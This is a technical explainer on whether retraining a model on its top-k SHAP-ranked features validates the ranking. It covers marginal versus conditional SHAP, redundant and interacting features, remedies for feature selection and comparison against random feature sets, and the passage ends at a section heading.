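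Cases with $x_1=x_2=-1$ have shares of the same size with the opposite sign. The global scores are therefore 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ under the marginal rule, and 0.2 each under the conditional rule. Because the features tie under the conditional rule, a small estimation error could put $x_2$ first. Retraining on the top feature gives 90% accuracy whichever feature ranks first, so the test can't show which ranking describes the model.

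### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether a feature like $x_2$ should get any credit. Marginal SHAP values satisfy the Dummy condition, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. Conditional SHAP values violate it, as the table shows.

Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is right for every purpose. They recommend the marginal rule for most explanations, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. They prefer to spread credit across correlated features when the aim is to discover informative genes, as in their leukaemia experiment.

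The conditional rule can also expose indirect reliance on a sensitive feature. A lender might leave race out of a model but include postcode, which can stand in for it. The conditional rule can then give race a nonzero attribution, whereas the marginal rule gives it zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find such stand-ins.

They also found that attributions can be true to the data without the conditional rule. In their gene experiment, they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated features. Marginal SHAP values for the elastic net recovered the true genes about as well as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

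Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more pessimistic. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they call the choice between the rules a catch-22.

Kumar and colleagues object that the conditional rule makes scores depend on which columns the analyst chooses to count. Suppose independent features $A$ and $B$ add 4 and 6 to a prediction, so $B$ ranks first. If a column $C$ that exactly copies $B$ is added without changing any prediction, the conditional rule gives $B$ and $C$ 3 each and leaves $A$ with 4, so $A$ now ranks first. In their fairness example, $B$ is a sensitive feature and $C$ looks innocent, and an audit that includes $C$ would give different numbers from one that leaves it out, even though the model is effectively the same.

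The marginal rule avoids this problem but runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a very high weight with a very low BMI. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial rows SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

This objection also applies to the copied feature. The claim that the full model uses only $x_1$ is about rows where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and the data contain no such rows. The distinction still matters because the model does something definite when the columns differ, as in the software fault, and its users may need to know what. But which column the model uses may be an accident of training. With two identical columns, the same algorithm might pick $x_1$ with one random seed and $x_2$ with another. The faithful rankings of those two models would be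 opposites, and both would pass the test.

If a faithful ranking is one that describes what the trained model relies on, the marginal ranking is right in this example. The retraining test can't confirm that, because its result depends on what the data contain. *GANMEX* (2020), which tested explanations of image classifiers, similarly notes that scores from retrained models indicate how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas hiding pixels from one trained model measures that particular model.

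### Two different value functions

The last column of the table points to the formal reason. SHAP works with one fixed model, $f$, and hides features from it by the marginal or the conditional rule. Retraining instead uses the output of a new model, $f_S$, trained on the features in a subset $S$ alone:

$$v_{\text{retrained}}(S)=f_S(x_S)$$

The fixed and retrained outputs are equal when $S$ contains every feature, because $f_S$ is then the full model. Covert and colleagues point out that for smaller subsets, the retrained predictions don't come from the full model.

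Retraining does have a close link to the conditional rule. Covert and colleagues prove that the two agree if every model is optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probability of the target given its features. For a yes-or-no target $Y$, the argument takes one line:

$$f_S(x_S)=P(Y=1\mid x_S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

In the middle step, the probability given only the known features equals the average of the probabilities given all the features, across cases with the same known values.

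This result supports retraining as a way to study data but undermines it as a check on a model. Optimal models all predict the true probability, which is a property of the data, so they have the same conditional SHAP values even if one uses only $x_1$ and another uses only $x_2$. Retraining can therefore show less about any one model as the models get closer to optimal.

Real models are not optimal, so retraining can differ from the conditional rule too. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, note that a trained model may not use some informative features, either because it fits the data poorly or because other features supply the same information. A retrained model can use those features.

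SHAP averages over every subset of the features, of which there are 524,288 for 19 features, while a retraining test at one $k$ scores a single reduced subset. The test also compares predictions with the true outcomes, whereas SHAP divides up the model's output. A correct SHAP ranking can therefore fail the test, because a feature that changes the output a lot has large SHAP values even if it adds nothing to accuracy.

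### How the choice of test decides the winner

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues showed how much the treatment of missing features matters. They trained a neural network to recognise the digits, then calculated Shapley values for each pixel's effect on the network's error under several rules for missing pixels. One rule set the missing pixels to zero, and another was the marginal rule. A third approximated the conditional rule with a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's outputs when pixels are missing.

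The rankings were compared by removing the top-ranked pixels from 100 digit images and measuring how much the error rose. A larger rise means a better score. The pixels were removed in three ways: by setting them to zero, by using the surrogate, and by using a new network trained on the true labels with pixels missing. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rule used to calculate the Shapley values | Pixels set to zero | Surrogate | New network trained with missing pixels |
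|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels set to zero | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Marginal | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate, close to conditional | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

In the first two columns, the ranking that handles missing pixels the same way as the test scores best. The new network in the last column matches none of the rules exactly, but the ranking closest to the conditional rule still scores best, as the theory predicts. Covert and colleagues conclude that this kind of test measures how much information the chosen features hold, not how faithful the ranking is to the original model.

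The experiment trained one new network to handle any set of missing pixels, instead of one network per subset. The same study ran the ordinary top-k version on breast cancer data, using 100 genes from 510 patients to predict tumour type. Covert and colleagues ranked the genes by many methods, trained new models on the top one, two and so on up to 20 genes, and averaged the results. They describe the outcome as a measure of how useful each ranking is for selecting features. This description is more accurate than "faithfulness", and it would suit many of the clinical studies too.

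### How well fixed-model and retrained rankings agree

The theory shows that the two value functions can differ, but not how much they differ in practice. Measuring the difference directly requires training a model on every subset of features, which is feasible only when there are few features. Papillon and Miolane (2026) did this in *TopoSHAP* with six inputs of an unusual kind.

Papillon and Miolane studied neural networks for structured data such as molecules. In a molecule, these networks pass information between atoms, bonds and rings along different routes, such as one that links neighbouring atoms and another that links bonds to the rings that contain them. Each route is a separate part of the network, and Papillon and Miolane treated six routes as the players in Shapley's formula.

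For each of twelve combinations of dataset and training settings, they trained a separate network on each of the 64 subsets of the six routes. They repeated this with three seeds, for a total of 2,304 networks, and used the test scores to calculate each route's Shapley value under retraining. For comparison, they briefly trained a network with all six routes, then switched routes off without retraining and calculated the Shapley values again.

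The two sets of values agreed only weakly. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 72 pairs, it was 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.52) with the fixed network's raw outputs as the score, and 0.32 (0.06 to 0.60) with accuracy as the score.

The correlations behind these averages vary widely, from −0.37 to 0.94 across individual settings with raw outputs. The lowest value came from MUTAG, a small set of molecules, where the correlation rose to 0.89 when the score changed to accuracy. A correlation over only six items is also unstable. On NCI1, another molecular dataset, it averaged −0.12 over the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.95.

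Several features of the design make it hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from retraining itself:

- The fixed network had only five passes through the training data, while the separate networks had the full training budget.
- Papillon and Miolane scored the fixed network on validation data and the separate ones on test data, and the performance measures didn't always match.
- The routes are parts of a network's architecture, so the result may not carry over to columns in a table.

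The first two differences would probably lower the correlation even if retraining had no effect, so the experiment is better evidence that the two rankings can differ than of how much they usually differ.

Papillon and Miolane caution that values from one fixed model don't show what a separately trained model would need. If two routes carry the same information, a network may learn to rely on just one, while a new network could work with either. Likewise, in the top-k test, the features that are enough for a new model don't show which features the original model relied on.

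Their scores also include a case where passing the check is uninformative. In a task called Alkane-Carbonyl, networks with all six routes averaged 96.7% accuracy, and so did networks with none of the routes, which saw only the features of the individual atoms. Matching the full model's accuracy on this task is therefore no evidence for a ranking of the routes. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the corresponding figures were 84.8% and 63.2%, so a subset of routes had to contribute something to match the full model.

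### What the test does well

The main advantage of retraining is that it avoids unnatural inputs. If you hide features from a trained model by filling in other values, its accuracy may fall because the features mattered or because the altered rows are unlike its training data. A model retrained on only the top-ranked features trains and makes predictions on the same columns, and every row contains values from a real case.

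For this reason, Sarpong and Commey call retraining tests one of the more defensible criteria of faithfulness. They consider both keeping the top features and removing them, and note that the computation needed for retraining has limited the tests to small experiments. Retraining on a table with 19 columns and 2,000 patients rarely takes enough computation to be an obstacle.

The survey's endorsement is limited because it concerns explanations of single predictions, whereas a global ranking removes the same columns from every row. For the removal version, the survey also defines success as a larger drop in accuracy than from removing random features. It doesn't suggest that near-equal accuracy is enough by itself, and it advises against treating any single measure as authoritative.

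Cai and colleagues give a more specific reason to keep the top features instead of removing them. To do well in the removal version, a ranking must find every feature relevant to the task, including any that the model never used. In the keep version, the chosen features only have to be useful, which Cai and colleagues consider closer to the model's behaviour. In their experiments on three image datasets, Integrated Gradients, a method with strong theoretical support, consistently ranked ahead of two simpler methods in the keep version. In the removal version, the order of the methods was inconsistent, and all three ranked below random choice.

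This is some evidence for the keep version, but the expected order came from theory rather than a known answer. A drawback of the easier requirement is that the chosen features only have to be useful, so an unused copy such as $x_2$ passes as easily as the original. Cai and colleagues' preferred remedy is to retrain only the last layer of the network, which leaves most of the explained model in place. But most models for tabular data, such as boosted trees, have no equivalent layer.

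A failed check can be more informative than a passed one. Suppose we replace the copy $x_2$ with a coin flip unrelated to the target, and a ranking puts the coin flip first. The reduced model will be right 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the full model. The full model must therefore have got its accuracy from something other than the coin flip.

If the full model relied only on the top $k$ features, a model retrained on those features alone could learn the same rule. A large accuracy gap therefore means that the full model drew useful information from other features, provided retraining used enough data and suitable settings to recover the rule.

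A large gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is wrong. The analyst may have set $k$ too low, and even a correct ranking can fail this test when features are redundant. Without redundancy, a large gap is good evidence that the ranking missed something important to the model's accuracy, especially if the omitted features had only a tiny share of the total SHAP importance.

Redundancy also determines how strongly a pass supports the ranking. Suppose a correct ranking would pass 95% of the time. If the features overlap so much that a wrong ranking would pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the ranking is correct by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If a wrong ranking would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 19. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to find out separately how often other feature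 sets would pass.

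## How a correct SHAP ranking can fail the test

SHAP scores each feature separately, but a reduced model's accuracy depends on how its features work in combination. The $k$ features with the highest scores may not be the best set of $k$, so even a correct ranking can leave a large accuracy gap.

This problem was known long before SHAP. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, gave a counterexample to the claim that the best set of features must contain the best single feature. Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, cites a case in which the most accurate of three measurements works better with the third most accurate than with the second. Both papers assume that the measurements are independent within each class, so the problem can occur even when no measurement duplicates another.

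Two small examples show how a correct SHAP ranking can fail the test. In both, every feature is +1 or −1 equally often, and the SHAP values are exact. The score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. The reduced models have unlimited data, so none of the gaps in score come from poor training.

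### Two copies crowd out a third feature

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent, and let $A'$ be an exact copy of $A$. The target is $2A+0.8B$, and the full model is

$$f=A+A'+0.8B$$

The model predicts perfectly because $A+A'=2A$ in every row. An elastic net could produce such a model.

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times the feature's value minus its average, with the subtraction done first. The averages here are zero, so the mean absolute SHAP values are 1 for $A$, 1 for $A'$ and 0.8 for $B$. The conditional rule gives the same scores. The ranking also describes the model well, since flipping either $A$ or $A'$ on its own changes the output by 2, and flipping $B$ changes it by 1.6.

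The top two features are therefore $A$ and $A'$. A model retrained on them can learn the $2A$ part of the target but nothing about $B$. The two parts have variances of $2^2=4$ and $0.8^2=0.64$, so

$$R^2=\frac{4}{4+0.64}\approx 0.86$$

Retraining on $A$ and $B$ would give an $R^2$ of 1. The ranking fails at $k=2$ because its second feature adds nothing to the first. The two catheter columns in Gao and colleagues' top five are a real example of redundant features taking up places in a ranking, though the other three features were enough for their model to pass.

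More copies can cause the opposite problem. If the model spreads the same weight over four copies of $A$, each scores 0.5 and $B$ ranks first with 0.8. At $k=1$ the reduced model uses only $B$ and has an $R^2$ of 0.14, although any one copy of $A$ would give 0.86. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes the same effect with many correlated features, which can each miss the top ten even though their combined score would put them there.

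### An interaction splits its credit

In the second example, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all independent, and the target and the model are both

$$f=AB+0.6C$$

The product $AB$ is +1 when $A$ and $B$ match and −1 when they differ. Knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the product, so the one that comes second in an ordering gets all the credit. Averaged over the orderings, each gets half, and the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 for $A$, 0.5 for $B$ and 0.6 for $C$.

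The top two features are $C$ and either $A$ or $B$. But $A$ and $B$ are useless without each other, so the reduced model explains only the variance from $C$, which is 0.36 of a total of 1.36. The table compares the two examples at each cut-off.

| Example | $k$ | Top $k$ by SHAP | $R^2$ | Best set of $k$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | $A$ | 0.86 | $A$ | 0.86 |
| Copies | 2 | $A$, $A'$ | 0.86 | $A$, $B$ | 1.00 |
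| Interaction | 1 | $C$ | 0.26 | $C$ | 0.26 |
| Interaction | 2 | $C$ and $A$ or $B$ | 0.26 | $A$, $B$ | 0.74 |
| Both | 3 | All | 1.00 | All | 1.00 |

The ranking is less clearly faithful here. Flipping $A$ moves the output by 2 and flipping $C$ by only 1.2, so changing one feature at a time would rank $A$ and $B$ above $C$. SHAP puts $C$ first because it divides the joint effect of $A$ and $B$ between them. The calculation is correct, but whether the order is right depends on whether a shared effect should be divided.

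SHAP can still rank features well when they interact. Lundberg and colleagues simulated independent features with strong three-way interactions and found that SHAP ranked them better for feature selection than two common alternatives, gain (the reduction in training error from a tree's splits on a feature) and permutation importance (the rise in error when a feature's column is shuffled). This comparison doesn't show that SHAP's top $k$ features were the best possible set.

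### Why averaging over subsets causes the failures

A feature is useful to a set if it adds something to the other members. Its Shapley value instead averages what it adds to every possible subset, including many that nobody would choose. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses two imaginary games to show how this average can mislead.

The first game is a taxi ride past the homes of players 1 and 2 to the home of player 3. The fare is 3 to player 1's home, 7 to player 2's and 10 to player 3's. The players' Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. When player 3 is in the taxi, the fare is 10 whether or not the others come, so players 1 and 2 add nothing to the best set even though their Shapley values are positive.

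In the second game, player 1 earns nothing alone but raises the payoff of any team it joins to 10. Players 2 and 3 each earn 7 alone, and they also earn a total of 7 together. The Shapley values of players 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 4, so the top two are players 2 and 3, who earn 7 as a team. Replacing either of them with player 1 would raise the payoff to 10.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives a statistical version of the taxi ride. $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the target, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each step. The additional target variance a feature explains depends on which features are already known. The last column averages this amount over the six possible feature orders.

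| Feature | Variance it adds | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 if it comes first, otherwise 0 | 2/6 |
| $X_2$ | 2 if it comes first, 1 if only $X_1$ is known, 0 once $X_3$ is known | 5/6 |
| $X_3$ | 3 if it comes first, 2 if only $X_1$ is known, 1 once $X_2$ is known | 11/6 |

Once $X_3$ is known, the other two features are redundant, but $X_2$ still scores 5/6. With only these three features, this does no harm as long as $X_3$ ranks first. But if the target also depends on an independent feature $D$ that explains 0.5 units of variance, $D$ has a Shapley value of 0.5. This is below that of $X_2$, so the top two features are $X_3$ and $X_2$. Together they explain 3 of the 3.5 units of variance that the features can explain, while $X_3$ and $D$ would explain all 3.5.

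These scores come from refitting a model on each subset. For the ideal model, which predicts from $X_3$ and $D$ alone, marginal SHAP would give $X_1$ and $X_2$ zero, and the problem would disappear. The problem remains under conditional SHAP, and under marginal SHAP if the trained model uses the redundant features.

The same distinction matters for the criticism in *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023), which also uses refitted models. The paper calls the effect of correlation on importance scores "correlation distortion". If the target depends on $X_1$ alone but $X_1$ is one of $d$ identical features, the Shapley value of $X_1$ is $1/d$ of what it would be without the copies. If the target's formula instead uses every feature except $X_1$, then $X_1$ can still get a large score because it is a copy of the others.

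Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take a lot of computation and offer little beyond LOCO (leave out covariates), which retrains without one feature and measures the rise in error. LOCO also has trouble with copies. In the copies example, removing either $A$ or $A'$ alone doesn't raise the error, because the other remains. An analyst who discarded every feature with a LOCO score of zero would lose both and be left with $B$ and an $R^2$ of 0.14. Verdinelli and Wasserman's modified LOCO divides the score by how much of the feature the others can't predict, but for an exact copy both quantities are zero, so the modified score is undefined.

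### What happens in simulations

Fryer and colleagues also trained boosted trees on a million simulated rows. The target was the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature, $Z$, was the same sum plus different noise. $Z$ adds no information about the target once the three features are known, but it had the highest mean absolute SHAP value (1.4, compared with 1.1 for each of the others). The top three features therefore include $Z$ and leave out one of the three in the sum. Given the variances in the simulation, the best model on those top three has an $R^2$ of 0.625, compared with 0.75 for the best model on the three features in the sum.

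We can't tell from the scores whether the ranking was faithful. A model that had learned the rule exactly would ignore $Z$, but the trees may have used it as a summary of the other features, in which case its high score could be correct. Alternatively, the SHAP algorithm may have credited $Z$ because it is correlated with those features.

In a second simulation, $X_1$ takes four values, one for each combination of two binary features, $X_2$ and $X_3$. Each of these two features has the value indicated by $X_1$ in 95% of cases. The target is usually positive if $X_2$ and $X_3$ match and negative if they differ. The SHAP scores were 1.43 for $X_1$, 0.50 for $X_2$ and 0.40 for $X_3$.

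For comparison, they calculated SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) scores, which divide up a model's predictive performance instead of its output. SAGE put $X_2$ and $X_3$ first and gave $X_1$ almost nothing. The simulation's probabilities determine the best accuracy that each set allows:

| $k$ | Top $k$ by SHAP | Accuracy | Top $k$ by SAGE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $X_1$ | 82.4% | $X_2$ | 52.5% |
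| 2 | $X_1$, $X_2$ | 86.0% | $X_2$, $X_3$ | 90.0% |
| 3 | All | 90.0% | All | 90.0% |

SHAP's ranking is better at $k=1$ and SAGE's is better at $k=2$. No ranking could be best at both, because the best single feature isn't in the best pair, which Toussaint warned can happen. A top-$k$ test could therefore favour either method, depending on the cut-off.

A third simulation recreated the secret-holder game with features that interact. Both SHAP and SAGE ranked the secret holder last, although it belonged to both of the best pairs. Fryer and colleagues tried 6,561 combinations of effect sizes, and the pattern appeared only in a narrow range where the interactions were slightly stronger than the direct effects. This failure may therefore be uncommon, but the simulations don't show how often any of the failures occur in real data.

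### Remedies and what they would choose

Several procedures can choose a better subset, but each handles only some kinds of failure. The table shows the results of five procedures on the two opening examples, with a limit of two features.

| Procedure | $R^2$ with copies | $R^2$ with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top two by SHAP | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Skip near-copies, then take the top two by SHAP | 1.00 | 0.26 |
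| Drop the lowest SHAP score, retrain and re-rank | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Drop the feature whose loss costs least after retraining | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Keep features with a positive MinShap score | 0.14 | 0.26 |

### Grouping correlated features

The simplest remedy is to go down the SHAP ranking and skip any feature that is highly correlated with one already chosen. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) did a cautious version of this with loan data in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. They took the top 25 features by SHAP and removed the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair, but never removed any of the top ten. This left 20 features.

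The revised set raised the AUC of boosted trees from 0.6641 to 0.6658, compared with 0.6687 for the full model. It raised the AUC of a more transparent model from 0.6720 to 0.6725. These gains are small and could be noise, since the study doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs. Crowding evidently didn't lower either model's AUC much at $k=20$.

Another option is to treat each group of features as a single player in Shapley's formula, as *groupShapley* (2021) does. This also saves computation because there are fewer players. In the copies example, the group of $A$ and $A'$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 0.8, so taking one feature from each group gives the best pair.

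Adding up the SHAP values of individual features does not always give the SHAP value of the group treated as one player. If the output is the product of three independent ±1 features, each feature gets a third of the credit, so the values for any two add up to two-thirds. If those two are treated as one player, they get only half, because two players then share the credit equally.

Grouping by correlation can't help with the interaction example because $A$ and $B$ are independent. *Shapley Sets* (2023) instead groups features that interact in the model. It would group $A$ and $B$ with a joint score of 1, ahead of $C$ with 0.6. But finding the interactions takes extra model runs, and the method would not group $A$ with $A'$ in the first example, where the model adds them.

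The analyst also has to choose the correlation above which two features count as near-copies. Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9, which missed the catheter columns. A lower threshold would catch more overlaps but could also discard a feature that carries information of its own.

### Re-ranking after each removal

A feature's score can change when a competing feature is removed. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) illustrate this with permutation importance in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. In their example, two features with a correlation of 0.9 are each more informative than any of four independent features. Yet their formula initially gives each correlated feature an importance of 0.27, compared with 0.72 for each independent one. Removing one of the correlated features raises the other's importance to 0.98, the highest of all.

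One experiment compared re-ranking the columns after every removal with keeping the original ranking. The task was to identify the type of land in satellite images from 36 columns, which recorded four bands of light at nine neighbouring pixels. With five columns left, the error rate was 13% with re-ranking and 48% with the fixed ranking. In all 100 runs, the first ten columns in the fixed ranking left out one of the four bands.

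Re-ranking helped most when $k$ was small and the features were highly correlated. In a simulation with little correlation, the fixed ranking did slightly better than re-ranking with five features. *Shap-Select* (2024), which selects features with a statistical test on their SHAP values, reports that repeating the selection on the reduced model lowered performance whenever it removed more features.

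Re-ranking corrects scores that are too low because features share credit, but it doesn't fix either opening example. With copies, $B$ has the lowest score and is removed first. With the interaction, $A$ or $B$ is removed first, which makes the other useless.

With four copies of $A$, re-ranking helps at $k=1$ but hurts at $k=2$. Suppose each new model spreads the weight evenly across the remaining copies. Once two copies are gone, the other two score 1 each, so re-ranking removes $B$, which scores 0.8, next. At $k=2$, re-ranking keeps two copies of $A$, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, whereas the fixed ranking keeps $B$ and one copy, with an $R^2$ of 1. At $k=1$, re-ranking keeps one copy of $A$, which is far better than the fixed ranking's choice of $B$.

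A more reliable method is to retrain without each feature in turn and drop the one whose removal reduces performance least. This solves both opening examples, but going from 19 features to five takes 175 trainings, while re-ranking by SHAP requires ranking only 14 models. The method can still fail because it never reconsiders a removal. In the simulation with the four-valued feature, it would drop $X_1$ first without reducing accuracy, then end with a single feature that gives 52.5% accuracy instead of 82.4%.

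### Redundancy-aware selection

Some methods account for redundancy in the score. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (Balestra, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes one that chooses the feature with the highest Shapley value, then penalises the others for the information they share with the features already chosen. It repeats these steps until every feature is ranked.

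Their Shapley values measure how strongly each feature relates to the rest of the table, without using a target. In the copies example, the method would choose $A$ and then $B$, because $A'$ overlaps completely with $A$. But a column of pure noise would tie with $B$, since both are independent of everything else in the table. As with SHAP, the Shapley values have to be approximated for large tables.

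MinShap uses the target and changes the averaging step. For each feature, it takes the smallest contribution to predictive performance over all subsets of the other features:

$$\phi_j^{\min}=\min_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\bigl[V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)\bigr]$$

Here $V(S)$ is the performance of a model fitted to the features in $S$. In the three-feature chain, the features' smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap correctly keeps only $X_3$.

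MinShap works only if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti call this condition null monotonicity. The interaction example violates it, because $A$ adds nothing alone but a lot once $B$ is known. MinShap would therefore discard both $A$ and $B$.

Exact copies cause a different problem. Neither $A$ nor $A'$ adds anything once the other is known, so both have a minimum of zero and MinShap would discard both, even though losing the pair loses information. The theory excludes this case with the assumption that there is only one smallest sufficient set.

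In practice, the method samples random feature orders and fits a new model each time it adds a feature. Zheng and Raskutti's main simulations used 50 orders and 20 features, which requires about 1,000 models. In those simulations, with 3,000 rows of data, MinShap chose the relevant features more accurately than LOCO and two other methods. LOCO did better with small samples.

The selected sets can also be too small. On California house price data, MinShap with a random forest kept three of the eight features, with a mean squared error of 0.346. LOCO kept seven, with an error of 0.320. The smaller set may suit someone who wants a short list, but it left out information the random forest could use.

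### A better subset does not make a better explanation

These remedies change which features go into the reduced model but leave the full model and its SHAP values unchanged. In the copies example, skipping $A'$ raises $R^2$ from 0.86 to 1, but the full model still gives $A'$ a weight of 1, and the SHAP score for $A'$ is still correct. It would therefore be wrong to present $A$ and $B$ as the only features the full model relies on, even though that pair passes the test.

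Re-ranking the features after each removal moves the test further from the original explanation, because every score computed after the first removal is for a different model. So if the final set of features passes, that does not directly support the full model's ranking.

To validate the ranking, an analyst should therefore test the original top $k$ features first and report any revised set separately. If the original set fails but passes at the same $k$ once the next-ranked features replace its near-copies, crowding is a likely explanation. If the score jumps only when a particular pair of features is present, an interaction between them is more likely.

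## Comparing the top-ranked features with random, bottom-ranked and re-ranked sets

A small accuracy gap between the full model and one retrained on the top $k$ features supports the ranking only if other sets of $k$ features would have left a larger gap. Gao and colleagues found that a model retrained on the top five features matched the one trained on all 19, but they didn't retrain on any other set of five, so a random five might have done as well.

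Analysts can check whether SHAP attributions are faithful by comparing a model retrained on the top $k$ features with models retrained on control subsets: random sets of $k$ features, the $k$ lowest-ranked features, or the top $k$ from another ranking. The learner, data splits and settings must stay the same.

Random sets show how easy the test is to pass, but in a small table they overlap heavily with the top $k$. A random set of $k$ features from $d$ shares $k^2/d$ of them with the top $k$ on average, which is 1.3 for five features from 19 and 2.5 for five from ten. The bottom $k$ share none, provided that $k$ is at most half of $d$, so they give a sharper contrast. Together, the scores can narrow down what a result means:

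| Top $k$ | Random sets | Bottom $k$ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the full model | Much lower | Much lower | The ranking found features that few other sets can replace |
| Near the full model | Near the full model | Much lower | Many sets are enough, but the ranking put weak features last |
| Near the full model | Near the full model | Near the full model | The features are too redundant for accuracy to test the ranking |
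| Much lower | Near the full model | Either | The ranking is wrong, or its top features overlap or lack their partners in an interaction |

Only the first pattern substantially supports the ranking, and even then the top $k$ could include an unused copy of an important feature.

### Placing the top-k score among random sets

Suppose an analyst retrains on $B$ random sets. The share of them that do as well as the top $k$ leads to a p-value, the probability of such a high placing if the ranking were no better than random choice:

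$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

Here $b$ is the number of random sets that score at least as high as the top $k$ features. If 3 of 99 random sets do so, then $p=4/100=0.04$.

If the ranking is no better than random choice, the top-$k$ score is one more random draw, so it is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the combined list. The chance that at most $b$ scores rank above it is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

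The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, when none of the $B$ random sets does as well as the top-ranked set. One random set therefore can't give a p-value below 0.5. It takes at least 19 random sets to reach 0.05, 99 to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001.

Dividing $b$ by $B$ produces too many false positives, as *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains. With 20 random sets, $b/B$ is at most 0.05 whenever $b$ is 0 or 1. A ranking no better than random would reach this threshold with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%.

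In a table with few features, the number of possible sets also limits how low the p-value can go. Ten features have 252 sets of five, so an analyst could retrain on all of them and get a p-value as low as 1/252, or 0.004. Five features have only ten sets of two, so $p$ can't fall below 0.1. If random draws can repeat a set or pick the top $k$ features themselves, the formula gives a p-value slightly above the exact one, which makes the test conservative.

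The analyst must retrain and score the model on the top $k$ features in the same way as on each random set. If the top $k$ score is averaged over five seeds but each random score comes from only one, the random scores vary more, and the top $k$'s rank among them is hard to interpret. The analyst should also report the median and spread of the random scores, because a p-value doesn't show whether the top $k$ outperformed the random sets by 0.001 or 0.1.

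A low p-value shows that the ranking selects useful features better than chance does, but not that the full model uses them. A faithful ranking can also get a high p-value, because it does no better than chance when most feature sets contain the same information.

### Random sets that match the full model

A random control can change a conclusion considerably. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared each of 47 published gene sets, most of them reported to be linked to survival, with 1,000 random sets of the same size. Of the 47, 28 were not significantly better than random sets and 11 were worse than the median random set.

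Random gene sets were linked to survival because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and 58% of the measured genes correlated with an index of how fast cells were multiplying. Almost any large set of genes therefore contained that information. When Venet and colleagues adjusted for the index, the links to survival nearly disappeared for both published and random sets. They summarised each gene set with a single score instead of retraining a flexible model, but redundant features would cause the same problem in a top-k test.

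In *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025) retrained random forests on random sets of features from 30 datasets, mostly of gene activity. They tried many set sizes, with 20 random draws for each. In one test, they trained on 90 lung samples and tested on 114 samples from another dataset. About 200 random features, or 0.4% of the total, gave an AUC comparable to that of all the features. If the top 200 features in a SHAP ranking had matched the full model's AUC on these data, that would not have shown that the ranking was better than random choice.

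The match depended on the performance measure. In the same test, random sets of every size were less accurate than the full model. AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, while accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates the classes. When Neekhra and colleagues swapped the training and test datasets, random sets matched the full model on both measures.

They report that small random sets matched or beat the full model in 28 of the 30 datasets, but that count includes 13 where the random sets only came within 2% or 5% of the full model's AUC. Random sets matched or beat that AUC in 15 datasets and failed in two. The looser matches may matter because several clinical studies of top-k sets report gaps below 0.005.

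Their comparison with published gene selections also weakens the claim that any set is as good as any other. In the five cases where the random and published sets were the same size, the published set gave higher accuracy, by 7 to 13 percentage points. For example, 51 selected genes distinguished two types of leukaemia with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 86% for 51 random genes. Combining models trained on different random sets closed much of the gap, but the combination used more genes in total. A control subset should therefore have exactly $k$ features and be used to train a single model of the same kind.

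The number of draws matters most when $k$ is small. If one feature out of 19 carries nearly all the information, a random set of five contains it only 26% of the time. A single draw will probably make random sets look bad, but about one time in four it will make them look good. For this reason, *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 random selections on each of 23 datasets. It tested methods that choose features without seeing the target, and none was significantly better than random choice across the datasets. Several of these methods had looked successful in earlier papers that compared them only with one another or with a model using all the features.

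### SHAP rankings against random choice

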